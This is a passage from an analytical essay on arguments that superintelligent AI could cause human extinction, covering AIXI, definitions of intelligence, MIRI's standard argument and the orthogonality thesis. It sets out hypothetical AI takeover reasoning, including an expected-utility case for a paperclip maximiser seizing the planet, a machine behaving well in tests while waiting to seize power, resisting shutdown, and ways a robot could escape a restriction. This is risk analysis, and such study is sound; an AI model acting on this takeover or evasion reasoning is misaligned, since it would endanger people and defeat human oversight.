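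Suppose AIXI is 99 per cent sure that the threat is real. If it disobeys, it sees a 1 per cent chance of a reward that can't exceed 1, so its expected reward is at most 0.01. It will obey whenever it expects more than that from obeying, even if disobeying would in fact earn almost 1. If it is rewarded for each binary digit it predicts correctly, such an AIXI could stick to a policy that is right a third of the time, which is worse than guessing at random.

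A dogmatic AIXI can have a Legg–Hutter score close to the minimum when measured on an ordinary reference machine. For any computable policy, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine that gives it a score close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

Pareto optimality can be defined without weights, but it doesn't distinguish AIXI from an agent that acts at random. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter later proved that every other policy is too. Whenever two policies choose differently, some computable environment rewards the first policy's choice and punishes the second's.

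Leike and Hutter call the reference machines in their proofs unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory criterion for which machines are natural. Markus Müller tried to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the stable set of weights he was looking for does not exist. We could instead accept only machines that need only a short interpreter to run programs from some standard machine, but then we would have to agree on the standard. Even the dogmatic machine in the 99 per cent example would pass this test, because it needs only about seven extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs.

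Another remedy is to make the agent explore more, so that it depends less on its initial assumptions. Tor Lattimore designed an agent called BayesExp whose average performance approaches the best possible from its current situation, whatever the reference machine. To achieve this, it must sometimes take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The guarantee still holds if the agent falls into a trap with no way out, because it can then easily do as well as any agent could there.

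Each reference machine therefore has its own upper limit, and "the most intelligent possible agent" does not refer to a single agent. Genewein and colleagues accept that this may matter in practice. They suggest training systems on as much data from interesting sources as possible, so that the data provide much of what would otherwise have to come from the initial assumptions, although someone still has to decide which sources are interesting.

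### An agent outside its world

All of AIXI's hypotheses describe computable environments. AIXI is not computable, so none of these hypotheses can contain AIXI itself. It can form beliefs about a robot body, a camera and the engineers in the room, but it can't represent the calculation that chooses its actions as another process in that room. It is like a video game player, whose thinking happens outside the game.

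This matters because many arguments for existential risk include the claim that a machine would resist shutdown. A machine has a reason to resist only if it knows that certain events in the world would stop it from acting.

AIXI can represent something similar to being shut down. One of its hypotheses might be that pressing a red button leads to blank observations and no reward forever. If the evidence favoured this hypothesis, AIXI would avoid the button, as it avoids anything that leads to low reward. But it would have to learn this as a pattern in its observations and rewards. A machine that understood it was running on a particular chip could infer that destroying the chip would stop it. AIXI can't make that inference, because none of its hypotheses includes a chip that carries out AIXI's calculation.

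In the version of AIXI that Leike and Hutter analyse, an environment can stop sending observations, which we can interpret as the agent's death. They treat this possibility mainly as a technical device, but whether AIXI avoids such an ending depends on how we define expected reward. Suppose one action brings a reward of 0.9 and then ends everything, while another brings 0.1 and lets the agent carry on without further reward. The usual formula ignores futures that end, so the first action is worth nothing and AIXI chooses the second. Leike and Hutter's replacement formula counts the 0.9, so AIXI chooses the first.

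The zero point of the reward scale matters too. If we subtract 1 from every reward, rewards run from −1 to 0. In an environment that never ends, this changes none of AIXI's decisions. But if the environment can end, the turns after the ending still count as 0, which is now the best possible value, so under the replacement formula AIXI has a reason to seek the ending. Whether AIXI tries to survive therefore depends on conventions unrelated to its intelligence, and its high score doesn't prove that a superintelligent machine would protect itself.

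AIXI's inability to model itself doesn't show that real machines would be indifferent to shutdown. Real AI systems are computable, so they could in principle model themselves. Language models have also learned from a lot of text about computers and how people switch them off.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) revises the theory so that the agent is part of the world. The agent's hypotheses describe whole universes that include it, and it predicts its own actions as well as its observations. The paper uses a reflective oracle so that universal agents can appear in one another's hypotheses. This imaginary device answers questions about programs, including programs that consult it, and avoids contradictions by answering some questions at random. The agents can then predict one another consistently, without an endless chain of predictions about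 predictions.

The change also affects what the agents do. Suppose two copies of the same AI must each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats its copy's choice as independent will defect, because it gets more points that way whatever the copy does, so both get 1. An agent of the new kind expects its copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates and both get 3. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that the preference for simple universes always leads an agent to expect some similarity between itself and its surroundings, which may include other agents. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because much of the same program can describe both agents.

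A reflective oracle lets AIXI represent agents like itself, which makes the theory more relevant to a superintelligence made of many copies. But no computer can implement such an oracle exactly, so the ideal remains uncomputable. Self-prediction also doesn't settle whether an agent will try to preserve itself, because an agent can predict that somebody will switch it off and still have no preference for staying on.

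### Can one scale rank every machine?

Suppose an agent has seen the digits 0, 0, 0 and must predict whether the next is 0 or 1. If all four-digit sequences of 0s and 1s are equally likely, any prediction has a 50 per cent chance of being right. The "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready extend this idea to search and optimisation. They show that no method outperforms any other when results are averaged over all possible problems with equal weights. The computer scientist Bruce Edmonds, among others, concluded that universal intelligence is impossible.

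Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems do not apply to their score, because it gives simpler environments more weight instead of weighting all environments equally. Four zeros in a row would usually count as simpler than three zeros and a one, so an agent that has seen three zeros does better on average if it predicts another. This answers the objection, but the advantage of one agent over another now comes entirely from the weights. That advantage carries over to the real world only if the world has the kind of order that is simple relative to the reference machine. The success of science suggests that the world is orderly, but this doesn't single out one set of weights.

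In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over some range of tasks, rather than success at those tasks. His measure accounts for what a system knew at the start, how much experience it has had, and how far the new tasks differ from earlier ones. Suppose two programs with the same initial knowledge reach the same standard at chess, one after a thousand games and the other after ten million. They are equally skilled, but on Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent. He calls skill "merely the output of the process of intelligence", and argues that with unlimited built-in knowledge or training, developers can give a system almost any skill even if it can barely cope with anything new. He also ties every measure of intelligence to a range of tasks, and would compare general AI with humans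 instead of placing it on a universal scale.

The two definitions overlap more than this suggests. Legg and Hutter leave out computational efficiency, but an agent that learns quickly from data still scores higher on their measure, because a slow learner misses rewards along the way. The definitions differ over an agent that follows a gigantic table of ready-made answers. Legg and Hutter would call it highly intelligent if it succeeded in enough environments, whereas on Chollet's definition its skill would show only how much knowledge somebody had put into it. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence.

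Chollet's distinction has limited importance for arguments about existential risk, because a machine expert at breaking into computer systems would be just as dangerous however much training it had needed. His definition matters more when the machine faces a situation unlike its training, such as people trying new ways to stop it.

The uneven abilities of current models pose a more practical problem for a single scale. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) test 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. For example, models must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, or name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answer 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but their average falls to 85.8 per cent when they have to be right every time, across repeated tries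 and closely related versions of a question. Visual perception accounts for 73 per cent of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helps much less there than with text. Yet AI models have performed at gold-medal level in the world finals of a university programming contest.

These figures do not measure how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries. They also chose questions on which a failure would look absurd. *HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also reports consistent weaknesses, which suggests that the problem with vision is not limited to one test.

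We can average any set of results, so a machine can have an average score even if its abilities are uneven. Genewein and colleagues point out that, given ideal algorithms, the Legg–Hutter score could rise smoothly with computing power while abilities at particular tasks improve in jumps. But we can't tell from the average where a machine is weak, since two machines with the same score could differ completely in their ability to write software or find their way around a building.

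Defenders of the score can answer that it is an idealisation. Legg and Hutter present it as a definition of intelligence, not as a practical test, and compare it with the mathematical definition of randomness. A sequence is random if it has no significant regularity of any kind, which nobody can check completely. If we called a sequence random whenever it passed a fixed list of tests, somebody could design a patterned sequence to pass them all. This is a good answer to the complaint that the score is uncomputable, but a weaker one to the problem of the reference machine, because there are many competing ideals and no agreed way to choose between them.

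Another defence is to give up the universal scale. An argument about existential risk may need only a machine that is far better than people at the tasks that would decide a conflict, such as planning, persuasion, scientific research and attacks on computer systems. If we name the tasks and say how we measure success at them, we don't need a reference machine, and it doesn't matter that some strange environment would reward doing nothing. A machine that sometimes miscounts coffee mugs could still be far better than any human team at finding weaknesses in software.

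This defence is stronger, but AIXI's optimality can no longer support it. Anyone who makes this defence has to say which tasks would be decisive, and give evidence that machines could become far better than people at those tasks and reliable enough to exploit the advantage. A weakness matters only if it affects one of these tasks. Poor vision, for instance, would hamper a machine that had to build equipment in a workshop, but might hardly affect one that worked entirely through computer networks.

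## How does the standard argument get from superintelligence to human extinction?

The standard argument needs a machine that is far better than people at the tasks that would decide a conflict, and it also needs the machine and humanity to end up in conflict. Authors set it out in different ways, but most versions rely on five premises:

1. People can build a superintelligent machine, and they will.
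2. The machine will persistently pursue some goal.
3. The goal will probably not be one that people would want it to have.
4. Pursuing almost any such goal to the extreme takes resources that humans need to stay alive.
5. If humans and the machine come into conflict, the machine will win.

If all five are true, humanity will probably die out. If the machine takes control but leaves people enough to live on, they will be permanently powerless, which also counts as an existential catastrophe. MIRI's *The Problem*, first posted in February 2025, follows roughly this outline. MIRI calls extinction the default outcome, and its research leaders put the probability at more than 90 per cent unless governments act aggressively and soon.

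### What the definition of intelligence contributes

If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, a highly intelligent machine is by definition good at finding ways to achieve its goals, but the argument for human extinction requires much more than that.

| Premise | What the definition gives us | What we have to add |
|---|---|---|
| People will build it | Nothing | Evidence about technology and developers' plans |
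| It will pursue some goal | An ability to pursue goals | A reason to expect a lasting goal |
| The goal will probably be wrong | No goal is excluded | Evidence about which goals machines end up with |
| Extreme pursuit takes what humans need | Skill at finding effective means | Those resources help with most goals, and the goal is hard to satisfy fully |
| The machine will win | Depends on how we define superintelligence | Evidence that cognitive ability brings physical power |

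MIRI supports the claim that people can build such a machine by comparing computers with brains. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. Developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas larger human brains would have needed a wider birth canal, which would have made walking harder. MIRI also cites AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without seeing any human games and was better than every human player after three days. Progress is unlikely to stop at exactly the human level given these comparisons, but they don't show how far beyond it machines will go.

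MIRI expects a superintelligence to have a goal mainly because it regards solving problems over a long period as "essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior". A machine that runs a large engineering project has to notice obstacles, change its plans and keep going. MIRI compares it to the chess program Stockfish, which changes tactics freely but never stops trying to win. However, Stockfish tries to win only the current game, and it does nothing to stop somebody from unplugging the computer. MIRI would reply that Stockfish has information only about the chessboard, whereas a machine that understood the wider world would treat people who interfered with its project as obstacles. This is a reason to expect trouble during a project, but for the machine to reshape the planet, its goal has to be very broad or outlast the project.

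The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any goal is possible at almost any level of intelligence. This alone doesn't show that a superintelligence will have the wrong goal, and Bostrom notes that the thesis leaves open how easy it would be to give a machine a particular goal. MIRI compares possible goals to lottery tickets, most of which lose, because most possible goals would be very bad for humans. But developers don't draw a goal at random, so we can't turn a count of possible goals into a probability without also knowing how training selects among them.

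The claim that the machine would win depends heavily on the definition of superintelligence. MIRI defines it as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, "including economic, scientific, and military ones". A machine with more military capacity than humanity would probably win a war, so the claim follows almost automatically from this definition. But the definition also makes it harder to defend the claim that people will build a superintelligence, because a machine that was merely better at intellectual work would not qualify. Bostrom's 2014 definition concerns cognitive performance, which makes it easier to argue that people could build a superintelligence but harder to argue that it would win.

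MIRI supplements the definition by asking us to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times normal speed and so gain about two hundred years of thinking time every week. It accepts that experiments would slow them down, just as a car that is a hundred times faster doesn't make grocery shopping a hundred times faster. But it expects a fast thinker to plan carefully, run fewer tests, and favour tiny machines or engineered microbes, which can run experiments much faster than human-sized equipment.

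### From badly chosen goals to accidental ones

The premises emerged over several years. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", such as acquiring resources. He meant tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted" (quoted by Bostrom). Bostrom thought the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an inner urge, whereas a machine only needs to recognise that resources are useful.

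In a book chapter from the same year, Yudkowsky criticised the habit of expecting other minds to want what we want. Old science fiction magazines sometimes showed a giant insect-like alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists apparently assumed that a creature with a separate evolutionary history would find her attractive. They treated attractiveness as a property of the woman, when it depends on the mind of the observer. The chapter is also the source of a line MIRI still uses, that an AI would neither hate nor love people, but could put the atoms in their bodies to other uses.

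Bostrom combined the two ideas in a 2012 paper and developed them in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that a superintelligence could have almost any final goal, but that many of these goals would give it the same reasons to acquire resources and remove threats. The book also discusses "perverse instantiation", in which a machine carries out its instructions in a way its makers never intended. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) illustrates this with an AI that is trained to maximise the number of smiling humans and fills the solar system with microscopic pictures of them.

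In such stories the machine has the goal its makers gave it, and the makers chose badly. MIRI now considers inner alignment, the problem of getting a chosen goal into the machine, more fundamental than outer alignment, the problem of choosing the goal well. Developers don't write a goal into a modern neural network. They train it until its behaviour scores well, and it may come to pursue something that only coincided with high scores during training. MIRI compares this to evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors pass on their genes, and one result was a taste for sugar and fat, which once led people to nourishing food and now leads them to junk food. MIRI thinks developers are so far from solving inner alignment that they could not give a machine even a badly chosen goal like those in the stories.

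Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, also emphasise training in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). MIRI says it did not draw on the book for *The Problem*. Soares discusses the book in a Future of Life Institute podcast episode, *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction with Nate Soares*. According to the show notes, he describes current systems as "grown not crafted" and therefore unpredictable, argues that people would get no second attempt with a superintelligence, and calls for an international ban on research towards one.

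This change weakens some replies to the argument. A more carefully written objective might prevent the smiling-pictures disaster, but it wouldn't help if training produced a different goal. The change also makes the argument depend more on how training works. The evolutionary comparison shows that a process which selects for one thing can produce creatures that want another. But we can't infer from it how large the gap will be in machines, because developers, unlike evolution, can deliberately examine a system's behaviour and retrain it. MIRI replies that good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that a machine shares our goals, because a machine waiting for a chance to seize power would also behave well.

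MIRI's own account of training raises another difficulty. MIRI says that current methods reward particular behaviours and do not produce a consistent agent that deeply pursues the goal its developers intended. That supports the claim that the machine won't have our goal. But if training produces a collection of local habits, it is also less clear that the machine will relentlessly pursue any other goal. MIRI answers that the ability to complete long and difficult projects requires such persistence. The argument therefore depends on that claim more heavily than the older versions did, because they stipulated a machine with a single goal.

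### The paperclip maximiser

The best-known machine of this kind maximises paperclips. Suppose its utility equals the total number it makes, and it runs a factory that can produce a million a year for fifty years, or 5 × 10⁷ in all. The Earth contains roughly 2 × 10²⁴ kilograms of iron, enough for about 2 × 10²⁷ paperclips of one gram each. The machine could try to take over the planet and use all the iron. If it fails, people shut it down and it makes no paperclips.

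If p is the probability that the takeover succeeds, the expected utilities are:

EU(run the factory) = 5 × 10⁷

EU(attempt a takeover) = p × 2 × 10²⁷

The takeover has higher expected utility whenever p exceeds 2.5 × 10⁻²⁰. Even if p is one in a billion billion, the expected number of paperclips from the attempt is forty times the number from honest work.

Nothing in the calculation represents hostility. People affect it only because they obstruct the machine's access to the iron and might switch the machine off. More intelligence would help the machine estimate p accurately and find ways to raise it, but would not give it a reason to pursue anything other than paperclips. Bostrom uses such examples to show that a goal can sound harmless and still be lethal, and to warn against relying on a machine's cooperation. A machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi might work peacefully with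 people for years because this produces the most digits, then try to destroy them once it expected that to produce more.

The result depends on the utility function as well as the machine's intelligence. Suppose instead that utility rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the number of paperclips approaches 100 million, and additional paperclips are worth nothing. The factory's output is now worth 0.5, and a successful takeover is worth 1. The machine is just as intelligent as before, but it should now attempt a takeover only if it has more than a 50 per cent chance of success.

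Limiting the goal is not a complete safeguard. Bostrom considers a machine that only has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it might be 99 per cent sure that it had counted correctly and met every specification, and it could use more resources to check. If each check removed nine tenths of the remaining doubt, the first would raise its confidence by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. The gains never reach zero, so a maximiser with no better use for its resources would keep checking and acquiring more resources for further checks.

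This argument assumes, as Bostrom states, that checking does not reduce the machine's utility. If each check reduced utility by as much as 0.01 percentage points of confidence would add, the machine would do two checks and stop, because a third would add less utility than it took away. The paperclip maximiser therefore shows that great intelligence and a trivial goal could be deadly together. How likely that combination is depends on whether real machines acquire goals that give them so little reason to stop.

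### When is it enough that a better plan exists?

The takeover calculation assumed that the machine would notice the option and act on it. Similarly, writers on existential risk often identify something that would serve the machine's goal better than leaving people alone, and infer that a superintelligence would do it.

MIRI uses this reasoning against the suggestion that a superintelligence would keep humans around to trade with. That suggestion is based on David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, by which two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. MIRI replies that trading with people could still be worse for the machine than taking what they have. When cars replaced horses, people turned many of the horses into glue instead of continuing to trade with them. The reply is sound, because Ricardo's law compares trade with no trade and doesn't cover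 theft, but it leads to extinction only if we also assume that the machine could take everything without too much effort or risk.

The inference holds by definition for AIXI, as long as "better" means better given what it has observed. Real machines have limited time and computing power, so for them the inference needs further conditions.

The plan has to be better by the machine's own standards, after counting its drawbacks and risks. Bostrom lists several reasons why even a superintelligence without rivals might not develop a useful technology. It might expect never to need it, or care so little about the distant future that developing it would not be worthwhile. A superintelligence with rivals would have to consider how they might respond, and Bostrom says we don't yet fully understand how this would change its behaviour. He also suggests that a superintelligence might suspect it was in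 a computer simulation run by another superintelligence, which could give it reasons to behave differently.

The machine also has to be able to find the plan. Suppose it could fully achieve its goal by opening an encrypted file, and the key is a string of 256 binary digits. A perfect plan exists, because the machine could type in the right key. But if the cipher has no weakness and the machine has no other way to obtain the key, it can only guess. At a trillion guesses a second, this would take more than 10⁶⁴ seconds on average. A more intelligent machine is more likely to discover a weakness or trick somebody into revealing the key, but we can't infer that it would succeed just because the key exists.

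Finally, the machine has to look for the best plan instead of settling for one that is good enough. The kind of chooser Simon described would stop at the first plan that met its standard, and that plan might leave people alone.

The inference is safest for plans that people can already describe. Stockfish doesn't play chess perfectly, but if a human player can find a winning combination, Stockfish will almost certainly find it too. Similarly, if a person can explain how a machine might copy itself to another computer, we should assume that a machine far better at planning would find that plan too. This is a good reason not to rely on a safety measure that a clever person could get round.

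MIRI's argument that the machine would defeat all of humanity relies partly on plans that nobody can describe. MIRI argues that people could anticipate a hundred kinds of attack and still cover only a small fraction of the possibilities, and that the machine could try many at once and need only one to work. If ten independent attempts each had a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 65 per cent. But if all ten depended on the same unlikely step, such as gaining control of a factory, the combined chance could be as low as 10 per cent. Failed attempts would also warn people.

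Russell, whom MIRI quotes, compares the world to a larger chessboard on which machines may one day make better moves than we do. The comparison gives us reason to expect that the better player will find winning moves we can't foresee. But chess players begin with equal forces, and even a very strong player can lose after starting without a queen, so the machine's starting position matters as well as its skill.

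### Extinction-level Goodhart's Law

Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A school judged only on exam results, for example, may teach pupils to pass exams and neglect everything else. Kovarik and colleagues formulate an extreme version for AI, the hypothesis that "virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme" would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true.

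A representative argument that superintelligence would lead to human extinction has four steps. First, any attempt to specify human values will be imperfect, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of physics. Second, an imperfect goal gives the machine reasons to disrupt its surroundings, since it can use almost anything as a resource. Third, enough disruption kills people, who depend on their bodies and environment, and the machine may also have reason to remove them because they would object. Fourth, no restriction will hold a sufficiently powerful machine.

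To illustrate the last step, Kovarik and colleagues imagine a robot whose makers have told it to stay inside a chalk circle. It could persuade a person to act for it, or build a second robot to which the instruction doesn't apply. It could rub out the chalk, damage its own cameras so that it can't see the circle, or do something nobody had thought of. The example makes it easy to believe that simple restrictions fail. The argument needs the much stronger claim that every restriction fails, and to support it they assume that the machine's power has no limit.

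Kovarik and colleagues make this assumption openly. They consider agents capable of "arbitrarily powerful optimisation" and leave open whether such agents are realistic. They call their hypothesis the weak version of the law because it concerns only what happens in the limit, and they distinguish it from a forecast that AI will cause extinction. As a rough comparison, any bridge will collapse under a heavy enough load, but we can't predict whether tomorrow's traffic will bring it down without knowing the bridge's strength and the weight of the traffic. The equivalent prediction for AI would require a quantitative law for how much optimisation is dangerous for each kind of goal, and nobody has one.

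Somebody can therefore accept the weak version and still think extinction unlikely, for example if they believe that real machines will never optimise hard enough, or that developers will build machines that do not pursue goals to the extreme. The four steps correspond to the standard argument's claims about wrong goals, resources and victory. The claims that people will build such a machine, and that it will pursue a goal relentlessly, are assumptions of the hypothesis.

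Kovarik and colleagues also ask what kind of model could test the four-step argument. It would have to contain humans who can die out and objects the machine can take apart, and allow at least one of the four ways out of the chalk circle. Existing test environments usually lack some of these features. In the boat-racing game *Coast Runners*, for example, a boat can crash, but nothing in the game could represent human extinction. The real world has all the features but is far too complicated to prove which strategy is best. Experiments with increasingly powerful AI might provide evidence, but could cause the disaster they were meant to investigate. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that a real danger of extinction might be "invisible" to current scientific methods.

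That conclusion applies mainly to testing the whole argument at once. They accept that researchers could divide the question into smaller ones and study each with a manageable model. An experiment could test, for example, whether training a system harder on an imperfect measure makes its behaviour worse by the standard people care about. Such results would be relevant to the quantitative question, although researchers would still have to extrapolate from weaker systems to much stronger ones.

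### How often people make the argument

*Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) examines how guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast reason about the risks of AI. Two language models independently extracted the guests' conclusions and the premises behind them, and a third combined the results. The first version covered 463 episodes and found 82 conclusions about existential risk. A revision from September 2026, which allows each conclusion to fall under up to three topics, has 209, of which 106 are pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral.

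Truong and colleagues then had the models group the arguments by their causal story. In one group, which closely matches the standard argument, a highly capable AI has goals that conflict with human welfare, acquires subgoals such as self-preservation and gathering resources, and displaces or destroys humanity. This is the largest pessimistic group, with 14 arguments from 12 speakers (about 13 per cent of the pessimistic arguments), but most pessimists gave other reasons. In ten arguments, for example, self-improving AI escapes human control, and in seven a small group of people uses AI to rule everyone else.

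Optimists address the standard argument directly in some of their replies. In six, they claim that the human urge to dominate is a product of evolution and that machines would lack it. This doesn't answer the claim about resources, because a machine could want resources as a means to something else without that urge. In four others, they claim that a truly intelligent machine would not pursue a single goal at everyone's expense, which amounts to rejecting the orthogonality thesis.

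One speaker called the story contradictory. It requires people brilliant enough to build a machine that can cure cancer but too careless to define the goal properly, and a machine that can cure cancer but can't see that the goal excludes killing everyone. This objection has some force against the older stories about badly worded instructions, but less against the versions in which training produces the wrong goal, because the machine might understand what its makers wanted and still pursue something else.

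These figures measure how often guests on one podcast made each argument, not how many experts believe it, and the groupings depend on the judgement of language models. Two people checked a sample of the extracted arguments and found no invented content in the final version, but this doesn't validate the later groupings.

Truong and colleagues also compared optimists with pessimists in pairs and looked for the points where their reasoning first diverged. They found at least one in 7,477 pairs. On average, 40 per cent of these disagreements were about causes, 26 per cent about forecasts, 19 per cent about facts, 11 per cent about values and 4 per cent about definitions. The last figure may understate how much the meaning of "intelligence" matters. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun has claimed that intelligence does not inherently lead to a desire for domination. In the first version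 of the study, the models classified this claim as factual, although whether it is true depends partly on what we mean by intelligence.

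## Does the argument use "intelligence" in two senses?

The standard argument depends on two claims, that a machine could be intelligent enough to escape human control and that the same machine could have a goal that conflicts with human survival. Müller and Cannon accept both claims only by reading "intelligence" differently in each, so they conclude that the two can't be combined. The mathematician Olle Häggström replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that a single meaning is enough. The disagreement is mainly about whether a machine clever enough to defeat humanity would also reconsider its goal.

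### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph on which every point is a possible agent. His orthogonality thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". "More or less" allows for exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

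Bostrom's main argument is that a search for good plans can serve any goal. Suppose a machine predicts what would happen to a piece of woodland under three plans:

| Plan | Paperclips made | Trees left standing |
|---|---|---|
| Build a large factory | 9 million | 100 |
| Build a small factory | 4 million | 700 |
| Leave the land alone | 0 | 1,000 |

A machine whose goal is more paperclips will build the large factory, and one whose goal is more trees will leave the land alone. Both use the same forecasts and would benefit from better ones, but no forecast, however accurate, determines which goal a machine has.

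The thesis fits David Hume's view that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every fact, including any moral facts, and still want only paperclips. But Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, a machine might have desires strong enough to override them, or become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. It might also be so alien that nothing inside it clearly corresponds to a human belief or desire.

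Bostrom then supposes that there are objective moral facts and anybody who fully understands them wants to act on them. He thinks a machine could lack some faculty that this understanding requires and still be superb at planning. The defence works because he defines intelligence as skill at prediction and planning. But if a superintelligence has to outperform people in virtually every domain, failing to understand morality looks like a gap in its intelligence.

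### What a critic of the thesis has to believe

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, concedes that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. The exceptions include an agent that wants to become less intelligent, and an agent that could hardly function because its goal would take five planets' worth of material to write down. He defends a narrower claim, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided the goal is not too complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. For machines that people could build, he makes a still weaker claim, that high intelligence puts very little constraint on what the goal could be.

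Armstrong begins with AIXI, which pursues whatever its rewards measure, so it could serve any goal we can turn into a reward. Nobody can build AIXI, so he imagines a similar agent with unlimited resources that designs a machine for our universe and gives it the same goal. He concludes that this machine would be highly intelligent. The thought experiment doesn't quite establish that, because even the best possible machine for a goal might not be very capable.

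But a critic who takes this position has to accept some strange consequences. There would have to be some goal for which a highly motivated society, with a million years and vast resources, could not design an effective machine. Neither training nor evolution could produce one either. The society would fail even if it pursued the goal itself, which, as Armstrong says, is hard to reconcile with what we know about people.

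Armstrong also considers an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. We could connect it to an ordinary machine with any goal we liked. In the woodland example, the oracle would fill in the table and the ordinary machine would pick the row with the most paperclips. Together they would form a superintelligent paperclip maker. To avoid this conclusion, a critic would have to say that nobody could build such an oracle, even though any superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of its actions. The argument assumes that the oracle answers honestly, whoever is asking. An oracle with values of its own might mislead the ordinary machine, and then the pair would not be very effective.

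Some critics expect all superintelligent machines to arrive at the same few goals, perhaps because they would all discover the same morality. Armstrong replies that the designers of a superintelligence will want it to keep the goal they chose. The designers would try to prevent any drift they foresaw, so the critics must hold that these efforts would nearly always fail. He finds it more plausible that humans can't design machines with certain kinds of goal. That would contradict the thesis, but it wouldn't make superintelligence safe, since humans might still be able to design machines with dangerous goals.

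### Possible goals and likely goals

The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, not how likely they are. Armstrong expects the designers of the first advanced AI systems to aim for a narrow range of goals, and he thinks the thesis matters to them mainly as a warning that intelligence won't guarantee good goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) likewise interprets the thesis to mean that there is no such guarantee. It argues that even if most possible goals would lead a machine to seek power, it follows only that we shouldn't be extremely confident, before we deploy a machine, that it won't.

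Critics sometimes treat evidence about which goals are likely as if it refuted a claim about which goals are possible. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) tests how AI models behave in situations from science fiction, and reports that its data appear to challenge the orthogonality thesis because systems that approach general intelligence seem to acquire common sense naturally. Such results could make the paperclip scenario less likely, but they can't show that a superintelligence without good sense is impossible, however many models behave sensibly.

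*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that separating intelligence from values is unrealistic. An organism learns what it needs to know to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden". This is a reasonable account of animals, but it gives little reassurance about machines. A shark's intelligence is also bound up with its values, but those values do not include the welfare of its prey. We would still have to know which values a machine's training had produced.

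Peter Railton gives a more specific reason to expect good values. He suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to other important features of the world may depend on each other, and he cites evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If he is right, developers might find it hard to remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging its other abilities. Leonard Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, notes that this is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because Railton does not claim that an immoral superintelligence is impossible. But if this dependence made such a machine very unlikely, it would still undermine the argument for existential risk, so an opponent of that argument does not need to refute the thesis.

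Examples of clever people give limited support to either side. Armstrong lists scientists with very different characters, from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton. Dung mentions a counterexample from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany. But scientists share human biology and mostly a human upbringing, so even a strong link between their intelligence and morals might not extend to machines.

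### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

Müller and Cannon reduce the standard argument to two premises. One is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The other is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Together, these premises are supposed to show that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

Müller and Cannon find the claim about control plausible for general intelligence, because we then imagine an agent like ourselves with far greater abilities. They find the claim about goals plausible for instrumental intelligence, which serves a goal without examining it. If "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow. One might reply that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence. They answer that orthogonality would then hold for only part of the machine's intelligence, while the machine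 that escapes control has all of it.

To rescue the argument, we would have to use one meaning throughout. Suppose that we choose general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals, revise them on ethical grounds and act on the result. Somebody brought up to count grains of sand could decide that there were better ways to spend a life. A machine that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance should be able to do the same. Müller and Cannon consider four ways to deny that it would change its goal:

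- It could not reflect on its goals.
- It could reflect on them but would not.
- It would reflect on them but never revise them.
- It would revise them but not act on the new ones.

They reject all four because people sometimes do reflect, revise their goals and act accordingly. This shows that a generally intelligent agent can change its goals. But this ability would make a machine safe only if the machine replaced a dangerous goal with a harmless one before it did the damage.

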